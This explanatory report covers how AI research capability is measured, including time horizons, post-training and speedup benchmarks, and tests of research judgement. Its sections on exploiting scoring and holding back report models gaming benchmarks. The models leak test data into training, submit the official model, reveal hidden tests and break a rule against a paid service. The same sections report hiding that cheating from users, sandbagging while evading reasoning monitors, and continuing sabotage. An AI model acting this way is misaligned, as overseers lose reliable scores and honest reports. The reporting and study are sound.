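The curve has the form P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58. With that β, the curve gives a 96 percent chance of success on a one-minute task and a 22 percent chance on a 40-hour task.

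A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

The gap between the two horizons can arise from small risks that accumulate over the steps of a plan. If each step carried a 1 percent risk of a fatal error, an agent would get through 69 steps half of the time and 22 steps 80 percent of the time. Halving the risk would double both numbers, so a small gain in reliability, or in the ability to notice and repair mistakes, could produce a much longer horizon. This probably partly explains why horizons have grown so fast.

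Accumulating slips can't fully explain the failures. In this simple picture, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent one, but for Opus 4.5 it was less than a tenth. Some tasks of a given length are easy for a model, and others are beyond it. METR found this with GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

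### From seven months to four

The 2025 study found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
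| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The usual doubling time of "about four months" is based on the new tasks and on models since 2023. The horizon grows eightfold in a year at that rate, compared with 3.3-fold at the older pace. About half of the drop in doubling time from 196 to 131 days comes from looking only at recent years, since growth also sped up on the old tasks. The other half comes from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 percent, making the trend line between them steeper.

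Outside checks mostly support the trend in METR's time horizons but not the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who did the harder tasks were also more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

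Fithian (2026) raises a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For AI models, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so this effect accounts for some of the rapid growth after 2023, but it doesn't explain the growth above 30 minutes.

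The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that the faster trend would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it as quickly. The trend had not slowed by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a work week.

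### Why the best models outgrew the test

The estimates have become less certain as the models have improved. These are the 50 percent horizons on the 228-task set, with 95 percent intervals:

| Model | Horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
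| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR needs enough tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which it fails half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) reports that METR's longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and that only 31 of its 228 tasks were estimated to take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of eight hours or more at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's result to something like 8 or 20 hours.

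Choices in the analysis also affect results more when models score near a test's ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve-fitting that lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older models. In May 2026 METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13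 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives an update with much longer tasks, whose lengths are estimates. The figure of about a work week comes from this update. It is probably the best available, but it depends more on guesses about human performance than the early figures did.

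### Training on tasks with a checker

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a programming problem and four pass the tests. In a common version of the method, each solution scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training program subtracts the average, here 0.25. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the four successes (now +0.75 each) more likely and the twelve failures (now −0.25 each) less likely. Over many problems, the model gets better at whatever tends to lead to success, such as splitting a problem into parts or testing an intermediate result.

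The model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 solutions fail or all 16 pass. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty and a checker that is fast, cheap to run and hard to fool. Programming and mathematics provide both the problems and the checkers.

Developers can ask people or another model to grade work that no program can check, such as choosing a research direction. But human grades are slow and expensive, graders disagree, and the model being graded may learn to write what graders like. These problems are the main reason to expect smaller gains on such work.

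METR's original tasks and FrontierMath are all scored automatically, so they measure models on the kind of work that training improves most. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) accepts that the gains are real and that writing code is central to AI development, but argues that this doesn't show models are advancing in the other abilities that self-improvement needs. His argument is logically correct, but it doesn't establish that those abilities are lagging. The November update provides some evidence that they are, since models did worse on tasks that call for judgement than on coding (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

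### Passing the tests and doing acceptable work

Some parts of programming have no automatic checker. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and a real bug report, and counts a change as correct if it fixes the problem and passes the project's tests. According to Anthropic, models went from scores in the low single digits to saturating the benchmark in two years.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. At that rate, a model that passed the tests 90 percent of the time would produce an acceptable change about 45 percent of the time.

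Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so not every rejection reflects a gap between AI and human work. A person can often fix a rejected change quickly, and newer models may write better code. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Still, the finding shows a score can approach 100 percent while much of the work remains undone. METR found something similar on its own tasks, where performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

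The human timings also tend to overstate the models' abilities. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee. In the original study, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on tasks from the staff's everyday work. If that ratio held generally, a model with a five-hour horizon would match 17 minutes to an hour of work by someone who knows the project. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because a contractor who spends a month on a project learns most of the background.

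*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their own companies. It finds that at 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations start from scores on Epoch's index, not from METR's measurements of the same models, so a conversion error could explain some of the gap. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at the current rate, so the error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

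### Reasoning and planning as components

Reasoning and planning meet two of the criteria for a component, since they help produce better AI and newer models are better at both. It is harder to tell how much further improvement in these abilities would speed up the work. Scores on closed problems don't show this, because those problems come with the irrelevant parts removed and success already defined. In the duplicate-filtering example, such a test would cover writing the filter and perhaps running the two small models. It wouldn't cover picking duplicates out of fifty ideas or deciding whether to trust a 1 percent gain, and those decisions could still limit how fast the work goes.

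The opposing argument is that broad gains in reasoning have carried over to research in every case examined so far. Anthropic writes that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. On the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic staff gave Claude, which were real problems with no clear specification, the success rate rose from 26 to 76 percent in the six months to May 2026. However, a Claude model graded the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed over the period.

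OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier this was only a target. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The gains also seem to extend to unfamiliar situations, which matters here because learning quickly in a new environment is closer to research than solving another olympiad problem. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models cope with new environments, called GPT-6 Astra "a meaningful step change" in both solving them and learning from them efficiently. His comment appears in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, which was unlikely to include an unfavourable one.

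This evidence makes it hard to argue that training on verifiable tasks teaches only narrow tricks. Most of it concerns work that someone else had already chosen as worth doing, and the training appears to transfer well to that kind of work. Models may later get better at choosing worthwhile work themselves, as Anthropic suggests, just as they once failed to explain jokes and then learned to. Longer task horizons alone are weak evidence for this, since a model can get much better at finishing projects without getting better at choosing them.

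## Tests of AI research engineering

In tests of research engineering, a model does a piece of actual AI research, such as speeding up a training program, repairing a broken experiment or training another model. The testers set the goal and the scoring in advance, so these tests don't test whether a model can choose a research question. They do cover much of a researcher's daily work of building, running and interpreting experiments.

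### Early tests

METR's RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024) compared AI agents with people on seven open-ended problems, such as writing faster code for a graphics chip and using small training runs to predict the best settings for a larger one. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. People scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

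Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, which helped most when time was short, but people gained more from each extra hour. METR later added these problems to the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. The best models now have horizons of about a work week, so the point at which people overtake agents has probably moved well past eight hours. But a horizon averages over many kinds of task, so it doesn't show when people would overtake agents on these seven problems.

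Two other early tests required agents to reproduce published research. In CORE-Bench, the agent is given a paper's code and data and must rerun the code and confirm the results. According to Anthropic, AI systems went from succeeding about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) is harder because the agent has to write the code itself. The best agent at its release earned 21 percent of the available marks across 20 papers. In both tests the agent knows that the method has already worked, which a researcher trying a new idea doesn't know.

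### Training another model

After its main training, a language model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns this "base model" into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example answers and then applying reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can post-train models on their own.

An agent has ten hours to raise a small base model's score on one benchmark, using a single high-end GPU and internet access. It gets no starter code or data. It may use any method, but it may not train on the benchmark's test questions, change the test program or submit a different model. The test pairs each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, for 28 combinations. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which post-training by the models' own developers raised scores less.

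The best agent in the original study was Claude Opus 4.6. These are its results, in percent, next to those of the untrained base models and the versions that the developers post-trained and released:

| Benchmark | Base models | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
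| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent closed a little over a third of the gap between the base models and the official versions, but much of that gain was easy to get. About a third of the gain came from function calling, where a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program. About another quarter came from GPQA, a set of four-option questions on which random guessing scores 25 percent. The base models scored below 25 percent because they often gave answers in the wrong format, and the agent improved their scores mostly by fixing the format. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, raises the base models' average to 18.1.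 The best agent, after ten hours of work, scored only about five points higher than this much simpler method.

The official versions are also hard to match, because their developers used thousands of chip-hours and teams of specialists. The test doesn't measure how well an expert would do with one chip and ten hours. Agents still beat the developers on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to raise one score.

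In one recorded run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma's programming. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to keep the test problems out and started training on about 203,000 examples. The training hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes, when it was 38 percent done and had an estimated nine hours to go. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, tracked down a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and scored 29 percent. A last round on 30,000 examples brought the score to 37 percent, up from zero at the start of the run. The agent recovered well, but checking the time estimate early on could have saved more than half of the time budget. The whole run cost $4.62 in model fees.

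The agents also tried few methods. All relied mainly on imitating example answers and spent most of their effort revising the data and settings. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, Sonnet 4.6 in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3 percent. Many agents stopped after two or three hours. Rank and colleagues think that matching the official versions will probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or new methods.

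Scores rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9, Opus 4.5 scored 17.1 two months later, and Opus 4.6 then scored 23.2. The choice of harness made nearly as much difference as that entire improvement. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 in an open-source one.

Researchers have since raised scores further by giving agents a more structured procedure, according to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026). One such system, AutoTrainess, splits the job into planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. It also has human expertise about training built in, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026), so its results are partly due to people. RSI-Dojo itself generates many post-training tasks so that developers can train models on records of agents doing them. Because post-training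 has a measurable result, models can be trained to do it in the same way they are trained to program. If this works, agents should get much better at raising a given score, which is useful even if a person still has to choose the score.

### What a 52-fold speedup means

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same working program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude can rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. The finished program must pass the same correctness checks as the original, since otherwise the fastest solution would be to skip the training.

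In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made a program run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast on average. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

The measured speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. If the original uses 1 percent of a chip's capacity because it processes training examples one at a time, grouping the examples could make it many times faster. Grouping doesn't help a program that already does it, and a company's main training code has usually been optimized for years.

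OpenAI runs a similar test, called NanoGPT, but most of the waste seems to have been removed from its starting code already. An agent has to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible, and its score is the percentage by which it cuts the original training time. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cut the time by 9.7 percent, a speedup of only about 1.1 times. The best human solution cut it by 72.38 percent, a speedup of 3.6 times. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, links to a November 2024 record from a public contest in training such models quickly. That record is probably the starting program, in which case the contestants had already made the easy improvements. Sol's result isn't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's because they are different models, but a difference this large suggests that the starting code matters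 a great deal.

Even if every experiment really ran 52 times as fast, research as a whole would speed up much less. The hypothetical company from earlier spends 30 percent of its research time waiting for experiments, so its research would become about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70 percent would take as long as before. The figure of 52 also measures how fast the finished program runs, not how quickly Claude improved it.

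The test is more informative for comparing models, because the starting code and the checks don't change. Going from 3 to 52 in eleven months is a large improvement at finding speedups. It also puts Claude far beyond what one person achieves in a working day, which is why Anthropic calls it "superhuman" at this part of research. The human figure doesn't cover how far a good team would get in a month.

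### OpenAI's self-improvement score

OpenAI combines several tests into what it calls the RSI Index, after recursive self-improvement. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), confirms the widely reported figures of 41.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives scores for four of the parts and for two cheaper models, Terra and Luna:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Luna | Terra | Sol |
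|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging OpenAI's own experiments | 50.0 | 50.8 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing fast code for OpenAI's chips (KernelGen 1P) | 29.3 | 22.4 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| Speeding up a small training run (NanoGPT) | 2.65 | 1.66 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| Post-training a small model (PostTrainBench Lite) | 38.8 | 29.6 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 41.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

The index is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't publish the full set of tasks, the weights or the formula. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on recursive self-improvement, therefore advises against reading 57.9 percent as a pass rate or a degree of completion. The scores support this, since Sol's four average about 47, well below its index. OpenAI's test suite has a fifth part, MLE-Bench Revised, with 72 problems in the style of data-science competitions. But if the index were a plain average of all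 five parts, Luna would need 105 percent on the fifth to reach its index, so OpenAI must be weighting or rescaling the parts in some way.

The scores on individual tests are more useful. Sol did about twice as well as GPT-5.5 at writing fast chip code, but both were far behind people at speeding up an already tuned training run. Terra beat the larger Sol on two of the four tests, so a stronger general model isn't always better at research engineering.

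PostTrainBench Lite is a shorter version of PostTrainBench, with three base models, four benchmarks and a five-hour limit. The score is the share of the gap between the base model and the developers' official version that the agent closes. It is capped at 100 percent, so an agent gets no extra credit for doing better than the developers. On the same four benchmarks, Opus 4.6's original results convert to roughly 38 percent, with twice the time. Sol's 50 percent is therefore a real advance, though the conversion is rough. OpenAI also says that the GPT-5.6 models "often collapse to a narrow set of strategies" on this test, a weakness that Rank and colleagues saw in earlier agents.

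These tests measure how well a model does certain jobs in AI research. None of them measures recursive gain, which would be evidence that an improved system is better at making the next improvement. The index has also been little help in following progress since July, because OpenAI left it out of the results tables in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra two months later.

### Debugging real experiments

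A bug in an experiment can waste a large training run or, worse, produce a wrong result that researchers believe. OpenAI's debugging test uses 41 bugs from its own research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments without hints about what to look for. These are probably the closest of OpenAI's tests to everyday research, because the model has to form a theory about what went wrong and decide where to look, with no score it can improve step by step.

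GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This corresponds to 32 of 41 tasks, four more than Sol solved. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is about plus or minus 13 points, so the gain over Sol could be partly luck, but the rise from GPT-5.5's 50 percent is too large for luck to explain.

Chan and colleagues cite the remaining failures as an example of the weaknesses that still require human intervention. If all the bugs took equally long to fix, a model that instantly fixed 78 percent of them would make debugging about 4.6 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the bugs it misses take people longest to fix, and someone would still have to spend time finding out which of its fixes are wrong.

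The comparison with people is not quite fair. OpenAI built the test from bugs that its researchers had fixed, so people automatically have a perfect score. The test leaves out bugs that the researchers gave up on or never noticed, and a model might solve some of those. But models are told that there is a bug to find, and in research, noticing that there is one is often a large part of the difficulty.

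OpenAI judged Astra's debugging score below the level that would indicate "High" self-improvement capability in its safety framework. In November it rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra "High", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), so the September model's results may understate what OpenAI's best released model can do.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

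An agent asked to raise a score can sometimes do so without doing the intended work. PostTrainBench gives agents internet access and lets them write their own training data, so they have many opportunities to cheat. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check every run's code and data. In a later batch of runs, it flagged 23 cases of test material in the training data, from five agents.

Some of the cheating was crude. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, which was labelled in a code comment as a way to overfit to the test. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a working model and submitted the official version instead. Other cases were harder to spot. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. In another run, it identified the test questions that the model it was training got wrong and wrote training examples to target them.

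In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after two and a half hours that the rules forbade using OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. After several more hours of failed attempts, it used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text available to the model by then. If so, some rule-breaking comes from models losing access to earlier instructions during long tasks, and a better harness could prevent that kind.

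Opus 4.6 was the best agent and also the one flagged most often for cheating, with 12 flags in 84 runs. Eight of these flags were on HumanEval, where it had only 12 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, since more capable agents are better at finding things to exploit. The evidence for a general link is thin, because the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags.

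When the checker catches cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score, which can make the agent look less able than it is. Cheating that the checker misses inflates the results, and the number of such cases is unknown. The checker is most likely to miss subtle methods, such as training on a public dataset that contains rewritten test problems.

Newer models still cheat. METR could not get a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's summary of the results in the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol often called its strategy cheating in its private reasoning but played this down or left it out when it described the solution to the user. OpenAI attributes the cheating in METR's tests partly to training that makes the model more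 persistent, so it keeps going when the permitted methods fail. Long research tasks also require persistence, so developers can't simply train it away.

If an AI system improves its successor by making whatever changes raise a benchmark score, any gain that comes from leaked test questions doesn't make the successor better at anything, including the next round of research. OpenAI saw a mild form of this problem on PostTrainBench Lite, where models at higher reasoning effort sometimes tuned their training so closely to the evaluation that the final result got worse.

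### Models that hold back

A score can also be too low because the model doesn't do its best. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that the model was sabotaging its work on safety tasks it disliked, the news site Transformer reported.

OpenAI's tests suggest that such behaviour would be hard to notice. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI wrote, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The tests don't show that Astra does this on its own initiative, and Williams was voicing a suspicion.

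External tests of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI summarises in the model's system card, found little behaviour of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute found no confirmed case of Sol sabotaging safety research unprompted. When the institute placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1 percent of runs. In 76 percent of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage privately but didn't disclose it to the user. Sol's accuracy didn't drop when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an incentive to answer questions wrongly. But Sol occasionally showed signs of test awareness, so it might behave differently in ordinary work. Astra might also behave differently from Sol.

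Testers can easily account for a model that openly refuses a task. If a model instead holds back effort without saying so, the result looks the same as a lack of ability, so a low score from a model that can do this doesn't prove that it is weak.

Most tests of research engineering do not involve safety, so a reluctance to do safety work would probably change a model's scores very little. If Williams is right, the effect on a company's research would be more serious. A model that did its best work on capabilities but not on safety would speed up capabilities research more than safety research, even if the company assigned it equal amounts of both.

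## Tests of research judgement

Even when a model can speed up a training program, someone still has to decide that the program is worth speeding up. AI companies seem to have kept such decisions for people. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), METR assessed the risks from agents inside four leading companies in 2026 and saw no sign that any company let agents choose its research directions or decide how to spend its money.

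### What counts as a right answer

A team may wait months for the result of a research choice, and it usually sees results only for the option it picked. If a team has fifty ideas and spends a month removing duplicate pages from its training data, it doesn't learn how much the other forty-nine would have helped. Important choices are also rare, so tests built from them tend to be small.

Asking experts is quicker, but experts disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. Opinions about untested ideas can also be wrong. In one comparison that Kanke describes, reviewers rated language models'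 ideas as more novel than people's, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

Every test of research judgement needs a stand-in for the right answer. *TastyBench* uses citations, asking models which papers will gather them faster. Frontier models did badly, but *TastyBench* suggests that citation speed is a poor measure of whether a project was a good choice. Other tests use benchmark results, hindsight or the opinions of experienced researchers.

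### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on 1,585 pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The model read a description of both methods and predicted which had won on most of the source paper's benchmarks. Each pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

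Without special training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the better of two research ideas 51.9 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs, it was right 77 percent of the time. A team that can test only one idea from each pair could use the trained model to choose which one.

People also found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language models, groups of five researchers who knew the topic were right 48.9 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 64.4 percent for the trained system. The difference is only seven pairs, so some of it could be luck.

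An untrained model that scored near 50 percent may have had a little skill, because Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent under this rule.

Wen and colleagues found that training GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help, as the model then scored only 48 percent. They suspect that the reasoning it learned from was unsound, because the model had generated it when its accuracy was still near chance. A good general model still seems necessary. The older GPT-3.5 improved only from 45 to 53.7 percent with the same training data, although it also knew less about recent research.

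Published papers mostly compare a successful new method with older ones and leave out many ideas that failed. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another project. It was right 63.6 percent of the time, well below 77 percent but still useful if the result holds up on a larger sample. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

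### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested Claude models on the smaller decisions that a researcher makes many times a day. In working sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to each of those moments and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which also had the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

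Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51 percent of the 129 moments. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64 percent, or about 17 more moments.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. As Anthropic acknowledges, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. Opus 4.5's 51 percent looks weak because in about half of the cases its suggestion failed to beat a step that had sent the session in the wrong direction. A fair comparison with people would also need moments when the researcher chose well.

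The rise from 51 to 64 is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests real improvement over five months, although a Claude judge may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The decisions are also local, because the researcher had already picked the problem and the earlier part of the session contained clues about what to try next.

### Agreeing with experienced researchers

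*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of others 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent for revised scores in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For the 92 pairs in the final test, they estimate that another experienced researcher would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time.

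The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. That may overstate its ability, because if 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60 percent. But the result is probably not all luck, since Fable 5 rose from 48 to 60 percent as it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

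Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite being instructed not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Whoever runs the test can easily fix this problem, so not every error reflects a deep lack of judgement.

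Baig and colleagues report that the other 18 models all scored within the range that guessing could produce on 92 pairs. These included GPT-5.6 Sol, which had clearly beaten its predecessor at debugging experiments and writing fast chip code. Skill at research engineering therefore doesn't seem to make a model much more likely to agree with safety researchers.

The experts' preferences are an uncertain standard. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right.

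### Choosing among one's own experiments

Kanke dealt with the missing outcomes by running nearly every proposed experiment. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five cheap follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. The models forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

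Two AI judges searched for earlier work, and three other AI auditors then examined the results. They rated 194 experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. About three in five experiments from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. The ability to propose worthwhile experiments therefore seems to grow with general ability.

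The models were less good at telling which of their proposals were best. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the models' forecasts, which were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. Working in teams raised the average cost of a set of five proposals from about $15 to $24, without a clear gain in quality.

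AI models also decided which experiments were valuable, and two of these three auditors were among the models being tested. The results of *TASTE* are a reason to distrust these judgements, though the auditors had an easier task because they could see the experiments' results.

### Six days on an unpublished question

The tests so far break judgement into single choices. To test judgement over a whole project, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answers. An author of each paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the agent's work like a conference submission.

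One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both, in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. For each it had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, further credits for GPUs, and full access to a computer and the web. People stepped in to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. These were the grades:

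| Criterion | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
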